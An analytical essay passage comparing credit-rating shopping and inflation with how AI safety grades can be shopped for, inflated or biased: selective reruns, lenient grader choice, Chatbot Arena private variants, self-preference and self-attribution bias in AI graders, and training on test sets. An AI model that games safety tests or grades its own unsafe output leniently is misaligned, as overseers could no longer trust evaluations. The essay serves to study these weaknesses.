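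They also report correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between the agencies' ratings. These correlations are between ratings, not errors, so looking them up in the table above would not show that shopping hardly mattered. Two agencies that can both tell a very safe bond from a very risky one will produce highly correlated ratings even if their mistakes are unrelated.

Corporate bonds provide evidence for both theories. In *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, Kronlund (2019) found that shopping had the strongest effects on complex bonds and bonds with a single rating, which fits Skreta and Veldkamp's argument. Issuers often delayed a less favourable rating until after they had sold the bond. Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default, but their buyers had demanded higher yields, as the wary investors do in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model.

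### How to shop for a safety grade

A bond issuer has to approach another agency to get another rating, but the bank can produce another grade itself by changing the tool, the test set, the grader model, the number of attempts at each attack, the version of the agent or the pass threshold. If each of those six choices has two defensible options, the bank has 64 possible grades to pick from. Many of them will be closely related, so they give the bank much less room to shop than 64 independent attempts would, but still a lot.

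Some choices are predictably lenient, as S&P's assumption was. A deployer that had read Wan and colleagues' comparison of eight graders could pick the most lenient one without trying the others. It could also test each attack only once, when a patient attacker would try fifty times. Or it could test a cautious version of the agent and launch a more talkative one.

The bank can also rerun the test without changing anything. Suppose its agent would handle 93% of all possible test requests correctly, and the bank needs 95% on a run of 200. The agent has about a 17% chance of reaching 95% on a single run. If the bank generates fresh tests each time, the chance that at least one of five runs reaches 95% is about 60%. With 1,000 requests, the chance of a lucky pass on one run falls below 1%. Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 separate items for simple tests and at least 100 for complex ones that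 involve long conversations. It also says one common fault of evaluations is that scores shift with superficial changes in wording or settings.

A developer that hires an outside evaluator can shop among firms. Several recent bills would have governments license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess AI developers. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, predicts that a developer free to choose among them will find a lenient one. He bases this on incentives and the history of the rating agencies, not on observed cases in AI. Even if every evaluator were equally strict, a developer could still shop among them if it could withhold the bad results.

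Repeated testing is often legitimate. A bank that fails a test, fixes the fault in its agent and tests again is using the tool as intended, and its second grade applies to a better agent. The bank is rating shopping if it changes the test, or repeats it without fixing the agent, and reports only the pass. A team under deadline may do some of both, and readers can't tell which from a report that gives only the final score.

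### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this kind in AI concerns popularity, not safety. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, assembled records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests from early 2025 to identify models that developers were testing under anonymous labels. They found 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that process images. A developer could release its favourite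 variant and leave the other scores unpublished, so readers of the leaderboard did not know how many variants the developer had tested to get a score. Sangiorgi and Spatt's model depends on this secrecy. The site also did not guarantee that the model on its leaderboard was the one customers could use.

The researchers disclosed a conflict of interest, as eight of the thirteen worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

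The researchers could not see the scores of other companies' private variants, so they estimated the advantage in two ways. First, they ran a simulation, but the paper reports its results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Second, they submitted the same Cohere model to the site twice without telling the organisers. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

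LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. It dismissed the 17-point gap between the identical copies as noise because the margins of error overlapped. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation's result depended entirely on how much spread the researchers had assumed. LMArena estimates that picking the best of 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes arrive.

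LMArena is right that the gap was noise, but a developer can exploit noise by choosing the variant with the highest score. The arithmetic from the first example explains part of the disagreement over the size of this advantage. The best of 50 draws lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5. The identical copies had margins of error of roughly 21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation was nearer 11, and picking the best of 27 identical copies would add about 20 points. The advantage therefore depends heavily on how many votes each variant has when the developer chooses.

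LMArena's better argument is that variants usually differ in quality, and a good benchmark should help developers find the best one. A retest can separate luck from quality. If a system whose true score is 70 got 75.8 because its owner picked the best of five tests, it will score 70 on average when retested. If the chosen model really is better, it will keep its advantage in the retest.

However, "better" here means better at winning votes on one website. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen on the leaderboard. The objection is fair, but there is still a risk that a developer with many attempts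 will learn to suit the test, and a retest on the same site would not catch this.

The site, now called Arena, has since tightened some of its rules. Under its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers can still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant early. But Arena marks the score of any model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A developer that wants its score listed shortly before public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the score if they differ. Nobody can halt the test of a public model once it begins.

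Singh and colleagues had asked for permanent publication of every score and a public cap on private variants, perhaps three at a time. The new policy includes neither. Waiting for fresh votes is an improvement because it corrects for lucky early scores, though a preliminary score can still make headlines on launch day. Arena also has more reason than before to keep developers happy. It raised $150 million in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), and now sells evaluation services to the kind of companies it ranks.

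### Cheap reruns and public models

Shopping for an AI grade is easier than shopping for a bond rating, mainly because another attempt costs so little. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, an issuer stops shopping when the fee for another rating exceeds what it expects to gain. Promptfoo's free allowance of 10,000 requests a month would cover about fifty runs of 200 tests, if each test used one request. In fifty fresh runs, the agent whose true score is 93% would almost certainly reach 95% at least once. The bank's staff can also learn from each failure how the attacks are worded, and adjust the agent to that wording without making it much safer. The bank need not tell an outside firm about any of these failures.

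Rating shopping is easier to expose when the developer has released the model, because outsiders can run the same test. Few bond buyers could repeat a rating agency's analysis. Suppose a developer publishes the highest of five scores, 75.8, for a model whose true score is 70. Twenty independent reruns would average close to 70, and readers could use that average instead.

The reruns would correct the grade, but they would not show that the developer had shopped. An honest developer that ran a single test would get 75.8 or higher about 12% of the time, so one high score is weak evidence of shopping. If a developer published grades for ten models and all ten were higher than the models deserved, the evidence would be stronger, because luck alone would produce that result only about one time in a thousand.

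Outsiders also need the developer's test requests, grader and settings, and the model must still be the one the developer tested. These conditions are hard to meet for a public model and harder for the bank's agent. Anyone can type questions into the bank's chat window, but testing whether the agent leaks balances requires test accounts and the bank's permission. Without the bank's cooperation, an outsider can't repeat the bank's best run or learn how many runs came before it.

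## Rating inflation: graders that please whoever brings the business

Rating shopping works even when every grader is honest, but a grader that loses customers to a more lenient competitor can also relax its standards to win them back. Economists call this catering, and it produces rating inflation, meaning grades that are higher than the grader's own evidence supports, or higher on average than accurate grades would be.

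Rating agencies usually answer this charge by saying that ratings sell only because investors believe them, so an agency that knowingly sold a false one would risk its whole business for a single fee. This argument holds if outsiders expose false passes often enough and exposure harms the grader enough.

### How often someone must expose a false pass

Suppose a grader sees one product a year and can tell whether it is good. A share g of products are good. The customer pays a fee f for a pass and nothing for a fail, much as bond issuers typically paid only if the agency issued the rating. An honest grader therefore earns g·f in an average year. Future money counts for less than money today, by a discount factor d for each year of waiting, so the honest grader's income from next year onwards is worth

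d·g·f + d²·g·f + d³·g·f + … = d·g·f / (1 − d).

Now a bad product arrives. Failing it earns nothing. Passing it earns f, but there is a probability q that someone exposes the false pass and ends the grader's business. Inflating the grade pays when

f > q·d·g·f / (1 − d).

The fee appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, so a general rise in fees makes no difference. If g is 0.5 and d is 0.9, the future is worth 4.5 fees, and the grader stays honest only if q is above 1/4.5, or about 0.22.

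This is an illustration, not an estimate. It assumes that the grader knows which products are bad, that grading costs nothing, that any exposure comes within the year, and that customers forgive honest mistakes. It leaves out fines, lawsuits and any moral qualms the grader might have.

If exposure takes five years longer, the grader collects fees in the meantime, so the threshold for q rises to 0.38. The threshold also depends on whose future is at stake, since an analyst who expects to change jobs soon may care much less about the distant future than the firm does. At d = 0.5, the future is worth only half a fee, so even certain exposure would not deter a false pass.

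### When a pass also sells a model

Now suppose the grader's owner also sells AI models, and each pass wins a model sale worth four fees. A false pass then brings in five fees instead of one. If buyers who learn of the inflation drop the grading tool but still buy the models, perhaps testing them with someone else's tool, the owner loses only the 4.5 fees the tool would have earned. Inflating is then profitable even if exposure is certain (q = 1). If buyers drop the models too, the owner loses 22.5 fees and the threshold returns to 0.22.

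| Share of future model sales lost on exposure | Total loss, in fees | Honesty needs q above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | No value is enough |
| 10% | 6.3 | 0.79 |
| 25% | 9 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 13.5 | 0.37 |
| All | 22.5 | 0.22 |

Nobody knows which row describes OpenAI and Promptfoo. A rigged safety test might hurt a well-known developer more than a small toolmaker, which is a reason to trust the developer. But a bank that has built its agent around the developer's model would find that model harder to replace than a testing tool, so it may remain a customer after a scandal.

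The assumption of four fees is also arbitrary. Many banks will have chosen their model before they run any test, so a pass would protect a sale rather than win one. But users of Promptfoo's free version pay no fee, so OpenAI would lose little directly if they all abandoned the tool. Nearly all of its incentive to avoid inflating grades for them would have to come from fear of damaging its model business.

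### Trusting investors and crowded markets

The calculation assumes that a grader is trusted until it loses that trust, whereas *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) lets trust build up over time. An agency that nobody believes can't sell its ratings, so it has little to gain from lying. Once investors trust it, it can charge a good fee for an inflated rating. The agency can therefore go through cycles of building a reputation with accurate ratings and then exploiting it with inflated ones. The temptation to inflate is stronger when more of its business comes from complex products. A new AI evaluator with a clean record over its first few years may therefore be honest, or it may not yet have found it worthwhile to cheat.

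Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, take the value of a reputation as given and look at who reads the ratings. In their model, sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives, while trusting investors take ratings at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and their pay barely depends on how it performs.

In their model, good investments never default and bad ones sometimes do. The agency gets a private, imperfect signal about each investment and then chooses what to report. If it reports "good" after a bad signal and the investment defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on. Say the signal is right 90% of the time and bad investments default 40% of the time. A lie then has a 36% chance of being exposed, which is this model's version of q. If the agency's future profits are worth 10, a lie costs it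 3.6 on average, so it will inflate ratings whenever it can charge more than that.

A rating agency can charge an issuer more when there are more trusting investors, because they buy more of an investment that has a good rating. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect rating inflation in booms, when trusting investors are plentiful and defaults are rare. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro also treat the value of a reputation as changing with the economy, and they add competition for skilled analysts as another cause. A boom also makes today's fees large compared with later ones. If a fee this year is three times what fees will be afterwards, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.22 to 0.67.

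Large repeat customers add to the pressure, because an agency has more to lose by disappointing them. Bolton and colleagues cite an SEC finding that 12 banks arranged 80% of a sample of subprime mortgage deals. An evaluator of frontier AI would have fewer potential customers than that.

Competition between agencies has mixed effects on rating inflation. A second good rating adds less to an investment's price than the first, so two agencies can each charge less for a lie than a single agency could. But each also has less future business to protect. In the first example, a rival that took half of the grader's future customers would double the threshold to 0.44. With two agencies, the issuer can also shop for the more favorable rating. Bolton and colleagues conclude that a single agency often serves the market better than two, despite the extra information in a second rating.

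They had reached the opposite conclusion about banks that advise customers on the banks' own products. Competition reduced overselling because each bank needed to show how its product differed from the others. A developer looks more like one of those banks when its tool helps customers choose among models, and more like a rating agency such as Moody's when its tool helps a customer produce a compliance report.

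### What happened when the incentives changed

To test how charging issuers affects ratings, Jiang and colleagues compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A change in the economy can't easily explain this, since it should have moved Moody's ratings as well.

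S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved it about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had weaker credit, where Jiang and colleagues expected the conflict of interest to be greatest.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) gives an explanation of the same episode that is more favorable to S&P. Its ratings may have risen because issuers that paid it, and so had contracts with it, shared information they kept from the public. The study found that more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, and that these agencies became better at predicting defaults relative to investor-paid ones. This is serious evidence against assuming that every higher rating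 was inflated. The explanation also fits the finding about weaker bonds, since private information may matter most when public information looks worrying. It fits the finding about fees less well, unless issuers that paid more also revealed more.

The growth of Fitch provides a second test. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses data from 1995 to 2006 to examine what happened to the ratings of Moody's and S&P in the industries where Fitch's share grew most.

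Those ratings went up. For a typical difference in Fitch's share (one standard deviation, or 14 percentage points), the rise was equivalent to moving one firm in five up by one step, such as from A− to A. It fell to one firm in nine when the researchers followed the same firms over time and allowed for changes in their finances. For individual bonds, the rise was equivalent to moving only about one in 17 up a step.

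The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high. Those figures come from one version of the calculation, but bond yields support the same conclusion, since they tracked ratings less closely where competition was stronger.

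Rating shopping can't explain this. Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did, whether or not the issuer wanted them to, so issuers could not suppress the less favourable rating. The two agencies must have changed the ratings they gave.

It is harder to establish whether Fitch caused the change. Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where firms were improving anyway, or where default was hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and an industry's borrowing or profits, and accounting figures predicted default no worse where Fitch was strong. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) reexamined Fitch's market share with more controls for industry differences, and disputed that competition had inflated ratings. The evidence on government bonds is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*,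 which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share.

### Ratings above the agency's own model

Corporate bond studies have to infer rating inflation from averages. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) instead compares a rating agency's ratings with the agency's own calculations, for 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) issued between 1997 and 2007. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds, often including pieces of earlier mortgage deals, that a bank divides into new tranches. The agency, one of the three largest, used a model to calculate how much of each pool qualified for an AAA rating, then decided how much to actually rate AAA.

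The agency rated more of the pool AAA than its model allowed in 84% of cases, and on average it added an extra 12.1% of the pool. It added the most to the weakest deals. In the fifth of deals where the model allowed the least AAA, it allowed 42.6% of the pool, and the agency added another 26.8%. In the fifth where the model allowed the most, the agency added almost nothing. As a result, deals of quite different quality ended up with AAA tranches of similar size.

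Griffin and Tang found that legitimate reasons to overrule the model, such as an experienced pool manager or insurance on the deal, did not explain the analysts' adjustments. They also found that deals with larger adjustments suffered more downgrades by July 2009. The agency also departed from its published standards. Before April 2007, only 1.4% of the AAA tranches met the agency's own limit on default risk for that rating, and most of the others met only the limit for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that the tranches would have averaged BBB if the agency had followed both its model and its standards.

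This is close to a textbook case of rating inflation, but it does not establish the motive. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, looked for the motive by comparing ratings from two agencies. If issuers were only shopping among honest agencies, a tranche rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than one with a single AAA. Among 2,790 CDOs, the tranches with two AAA ratings defaulted more often than those with one, although investors had accepted lower yields on them. Benmelech and Dlugosz's contrary result was based mainly on mortgage securities and on data from before many of the downgrades.

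Griffin and colleagues had each agency's model assumptions for 716 of the CDOs. The agencies' estimates of how strongly defaults would move together differed by 57% on average, yet the agencies nearly always agreed on the final AAA rating. When Moody's assumptions allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's did, S&P adjusted its result upwards by about 7%, and Moody's adjusted upwards by about 3.5% when S&P was the more generous.

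The agencies did not discuss their assumptions with each other, but the bank arranging a deal could tell one agency what the other was prepared to do. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's team that rated these deals, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had refused one questionable deal. The banker brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

The agency that had started with the harsher view of a deal's assets later downgraded the deal more heavily than its competitor did. If the adjustments had reflected good news that both agencies had noticed and S&P's model did not capture, the deals should have held up. Griffin and colleagues take these downgrades as a sign that the agencies had set aside their own judgment to keep business. They add that catering and shopping are hard to separate completely, since an agency has no reason to cater unless its customers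 can go elsewhere.

### The case that reputation works

The best evidence for the agencies' defence comes from bond prices. If an agency delayed a downgrade to please an issuer, investors could spot the trouble first, and the bond's price would fall before its rating did. Covitz and Harrison (2004), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, looked for this pattern in about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. They found no important influence from conflicts of interest and concluded that the agencies acted mainly to protect their reputations.

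That does not necessarily contradict the CDO studies, because a rating firm could be honest in the corporate bond market and not in the CDO market. Covitz and Harrison used data from 1997 to 2002, when Fitch was still small in most industries. They also studied corporate borrowers, which publish accounts and have bonds that trade, so outsiders could notice a rating that was out of line. In terms of the first example, q was fairly high and the rating firm had a lot of future business to lose. CDO buyers, by contrast, had little to check a rating against, the fees were large, and a few banks controlled most of the deals.

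The agencies' other defence is that they made mistakes. The modelling errors that explain much of what went wrong in 2008 would have misled even an agency with no conflict of interest. But bad models and bad incentives can make each other worse, because the less certain the right answer is, the easier it is to justify the one the customer wants. One analyst at a large agency worried in an email that the firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, then joked that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

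Cole and Cooley argue in *Rating Agencies* that reputation keeps ratings sound and that the trouble came from regulators' reliance on them. Others doubt that fear of losing a reputation always improves accuracy. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that after the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform that increased the pressure on rating agencies, the agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative. An AI evaluator worried about its reputation might similarly fail harmless systems or write conclusions too vague to prove wrong.

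### What would expose a false safety grade

A bond default is public, has a date and causes a measurable loss, so researchers can count the mistakes in decades of ratings, though the mistakes may take years to appear. Becker and Milbourn note that agencies rate many corporate bonds ten or even twenty years before the bonds mature. AI safety grades have no equivalent record of defaults.

Some failures would expose a false grade quickly. If the bank's agent shows a customer another customer's balance, the customer may complain, and anyone can see that the agent should have failed its privacy test. Other failures could stay hidden for years. If the agent encourages customers to make risky investments, some will lose money, but they may blame the market, and no single conversation will be enough to prove that the agent gave bad advice too often.

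Even a serious accident shows that a grade was wrong only if the evaluator made a claim that the accident contradicts. Weil cites a breach in July 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which weakened safeguards and failed containment played a part. Such a breach would discredit an evaluator who had said those safeguards would hold, but not one who had only reported a score. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, observes that evaluators rarely say whether a developer should release a model, so outsiders cannot tell afterwards whether a warning was justified. For the same reason, an evaluator who was too lenient can escape blame.

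Blame is also easy to spread. If the bank's agent fails after passing a Promptfoo test, OpenAI can blame the bank's settings, and the bank can blame OpenAI's defaults. Both can also say, often truthfully, that the agent has changed since the test. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell a lie from an honest mistake once a bond defaults. They call this assumption somewhat extreme, and it would be much more extreme for an AI agent.

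Weil doubts that paid AI evaluators will stay strict to protect their reputations. He compares them with Underwriters Laboratories, an American company that manufacturers pay to test electrical goods and other products. He thinks that arrangement works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might hurt, so they insist on serious testing. An AI system can harm people who never bought it, and they can't press for serious testing by refusing to buy.

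Suppose a false pass has a 50% chance of leading to a visible failure, somebody traces half of those failures to the grade, and half of those discoveries ruin the grader. Then q is 0.125, well below the 0.22 needed to keep the grader honest in the first example. These numbers are invented, but they show how several fairly likely steps can combine into a small chance of punishment.

However, outsiders can regrade the same answers without waiting for an accident, which is how Wan and colleagues found the HarmBench classifier's false passes. If a second party rechecked one grade in four at random and caught 90% of the false ones it checked, and if every discovery ended the grader's business, q would be 0.225, just over the threshold. The last condition is doubtful because, even when a repeated test shows that a grade was wrong, the grader can usually call the error an honest mistake, as the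 agencies did.

Griffin and Tang could go further because the agency recorded the model's result separately from the final rating. If the bank likewise keeps the grader's original verdicts, an outsider can see how often the bank's staff overruled them, whether the changes nearly always favoured the agent, and whether they clustered just below the pass mark.

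## How a grading tool can favour its maker without any dishonesty

The grader's verdicts may already favour the company that made the tool before anyone at the bank overrules them, even if everyone at that company is honest.

### Two equally unsafe models

Suppose a developer's model and a rival's model each give a harmful answer to 10% of test requests, and the developer's tool grades both. The tool never marks a harmless answer as harmful, but it misses 20% of the harmful answers from its own developer's models and 10% of those from other developers' models. It will report a failure rate of 10% × 0.8 = 8% for the developer's model and 10% × 0.9 = 9% for the rival's.

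In a run of 200 tests, that is an average of 16 failures against 18, and luck will often produce a bigger difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, someone would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 0.01² ≈ 12,200

answers from each model.

Even then, they would not have found the bias, because anyone who saw 8% and 9% would reasonably conclude that the developer's model was slightly safer. They would need a reliable reference, such as careful human readers, to count the failures that the tool missed. About 200 genuine failures from each model are enough to tell a 20% miss rate from a 10% one. At a true failure rate of 10%, the readers would have to go through about 2,000 answers per model, including all those the tool passed, since these contain the missed failures.

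| True failure rate of both models | Reported for the developer's model | Reported for the rival's | Answers per model to detect the gap | Answers per model to detect the bias, with a reliable reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 27% | 3,300 | 650 |
| 10% | 8% | 9% | 12,200 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 132,000 | 20,000 |

The bias gets harder to find as models get safer, but it can still change a result. If both models truly fail 6% of the time, their expected pass rates are 95.2% and 94.6%, which fall on either side of the 95% threshold in Promptfoo's sample script.

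### Deserved and undeserved preference

Self-preference is the tendency of an AI grader to favour its own answers. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that this tendency was correlated with a model's ability to recognise its own answers, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). Much of the work since then has tried to separate bias from good judgment, because a model that writes better answers than its competitors should prefer its own.

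One solution is to compare the grader's scores with trusted ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as the difference between the score a model gives its own answers and a "gold" score that represents their actual quality. Another is to have a different grader score the same answers. Suppose the developer's model truly fails 5% of the time and the rival's 10%. If the developer's tool misses 20% of its own model's failures and 10% of the rival's, as in the first example, it reports 4% and 9%. The developer's model really is five points better, so the five-point gap in the reported rates doesn't by itself show favouritism. An unrelated grader that misses 10% of both models' failures would report 4.5% for the developer's model, so the developer's tool favours that model by only half a point.

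*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured bias depends on the choice of comparison. The study used four families of older open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Each family judged every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 requests, in both orders, for 9,312 verdicts in total. Models judged answers from their own family but never their own answers. When the researchers compared how much each judge supported the different families, Qwen seemed to favour its relatives by 16 percentage points and Yi not at all. But Qwen had written the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, and the apparent bias tracked answer quality almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95).

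In a comparison of judges on the same answers, all four model families favoured their relatives, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Adding human ratings of the answers to the calculation did not reduce the effect, but those ratings were fairly noisy, since the two readers agreed on only two-thirds of the items. The judges were also unreliable in a way unrelated to family, as swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict in 55% of cases.

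Familiarity may explain part of the preference. A language model assigns a probability to each fragment of text it reads, and answers from related models were about twice as predictable per fragment to the judges as answers from unrelated models. Accounting for this reduced the preference for related models' answers by 61%. However, Pombal and colleagues found that the preference was linked less strongly to predictability than to self-recognition and answer length, so the mechanism is still uncertain.

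### Mistakes that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues avoided most of the argument about quality by using tasks where a program can tell whether an answer meets a requirement, such as "no commas" or passing a test of computer code. Twelve models wrote answers and graded them. For each grader, the researchers looked only at requirements that an answer had failed, and calculated

R = (false-pass rate on its own answers) / (average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers).

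A grader that is lenient with every model has an R of 1. The tool in the two-model example has the equivalent of an R of 2, for its family rather than for itself.

On code, R was about 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen 3 model, which was not clearly different from 1. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a high ratio does not necessarily mean many wrong verdicts. The ratio could also be high without bias if good programmers make subtle mistakes that any grader would miss. To check this, the researchers compared answers that were about equally hard to grade. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups but fell to zero in the easiest. On simple instructions, most graders slightly favoured their own answers, but the result was statistically clear for only two.

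The researchers also tested medical conversations, where no program can check the answers, so they used a majority vote of five graders as the reference. GPT-5 favoured itself over other models by more than 4 points out of 100, while Llama 4 Maverick graded itself more harshly than it graded others. Self-preference was stronger on questions about communication and emergency referrals than on whether the answer had followed instructions. The bank's test may therefore be more prone to this bias, because judging whether an agent "agreed with" a risky investment plan is closer to the first kind of question. GPT-5 is also Promptfoo's default grader model, although nobody has shown that these results apply to Promptfoo's safety tests.

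### Does it happen with safety verdicts?

The most direct recent evidence comes from *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a set of 500 requests that test whether models recognise risks to children. Three graders, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, judged answers from several models, including one another's. The researchers used 7,489 verdicts to estimate whether each grader judged models from its own family differently, after allowing for how strict each grader was and how often each model failed.

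Being from the same family as the grader lowered the log-odds of a fail by 0.35, which multiplies the odds by about 0.70. An answer with a 30% chance of failing with an unrelated grader would have about a 23% chance with a related one. In the two-model example, the same reduction would lower the rival's reported rate of 9% to 6.5% instead of 8%, so that example may understate the problem. However, the estimate could include honest disagreement about what counts as a harmful answer. If Anthropic's models share a view on this, Claude will both write and grade answers by it.

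The effect was much too small to explain the differences between models, whose failure rates ran from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58% for GPT-5.4. Claude models came out best, and Opus 4.6 still had a low failure rate and GPT-5.4 a high one when the researchers removed Claude Opus 4.6 from the grading panel, where it had 70% of the weight in the combined grade. A bias of this size matters when two models have similar failure rates, which may well be the case when a bank is choosing between leading models.

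Smaller models can make cruder errors. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), the open models SmolLM2 and GLM-4 judged that their own families had refused nearly every harmful request, including some that ChatGPT-5 marked as not refused. ChatGPT-5 was a reasonable reference because its verdicts closely matched a human reader's. The small models may just have been poor graders, though, rather than biased towards their own families.

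Other studies found no effect, or found it only in some model families. After adjusting for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders favoured models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral graders did not. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests AI counsellors, used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to regrade answers that GPT-4o-mini had already judged. The two graders agreed on 60% of GPT-3.5's answers and 62% of Gemini's, which *MHSafeEval* treats as evidence against self-preference. This evidence is weak because an agreement rate does not show which grader was more lenient when they disagreed. Agreement of about 60% on whether an answer is harmful is also worrying.

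A grader's leniency can depend on where the answer appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the same action either in a fresh conversation or as something the model had apparently just done. The models often rated the action as safer in the second case, and in one test they were five times as likely to approve unsafe code. Just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so hiding the author's name would probably not help much.

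A tool that sends each answer to a grader in a fresh conversation avoids this problem. When Anthropic looks for misuse by customers, though, it has a practical reason to keep the grading in the same conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding, which takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It may have missed the others because it was lenient towards itself or because the assessment was quick, and these figures don't show which. Anthropic uses the system as an extra layer of defence.

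### Graders and models with a common ancestor

A grader can also favour a competitor's model if that model was trained on answers written by the grader or a related model. Developers often train one model on another's answers because this is cheaper than paying people to write them. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how far graders favoured such "student" models. Its leakage score averaged 23.6% when the same model wrote the training answers and graded the student, 8.9% when the writer and grader were different models from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series.

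The researchers also trained a Mistral model on the grader's answers, had it write new answers, and used those to train a second Mistral model. The average score was still 19.3%, so the grader's preferences had persisted through two rounds of training in another company's models.

Bansal and Maini converted the bias in their GPT-4o and Claude experiment into Chatbot Arena-style scores. The model trained on GPT-4o's answers led by 7 points when GPT-4o was the judge and trailed by 81 when Claude was the judge.

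These results complicate the choice of a neutral grader. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude to grade five models, none of them from Anthropic, to avoid having a model grade others from the same company. This is becoming normal practice, but if one of the five had been trained on Claude's answers, it might still have had an advantage. Developers seldom publish enough about their training data for an outsider to tell. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most models are related to some degree.

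### Tests the maker has already learned

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, guidance published in November 2026, describes how safety tests help the company decide whether a model is ready to release, which safeguards to release with it, and what the next round of safety training should focus on. Using the tests to guide training is sensible, but it can make them less reliable for deciding whether to release a model. Once a developer trains a model to fix the failures a test found, the model's score on that test may improve faster than its behaviour elsewhere.

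Suppose a developer's model fails 10% of requests, both inside and outside the test set of the developer's own grading tool. Training on the tests fixes nine in ten of the failures inside the set but only three in ten of those outside. The model's failure rate is now 1% on the tool's tests and 7% on other requests. The engineers did their job and made the model safer. But a rival model that fails 7% of all requests and never trained on these tests will score 7%, so the developer's model will look seven times safer even though the two fail equally often outside the test set.

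Any developer can train on Promptfoo's open-source tests. But OpenAI could also give its model developers access to the tests Promptfoo keeps on its own servers, which rivals can study only by running them.

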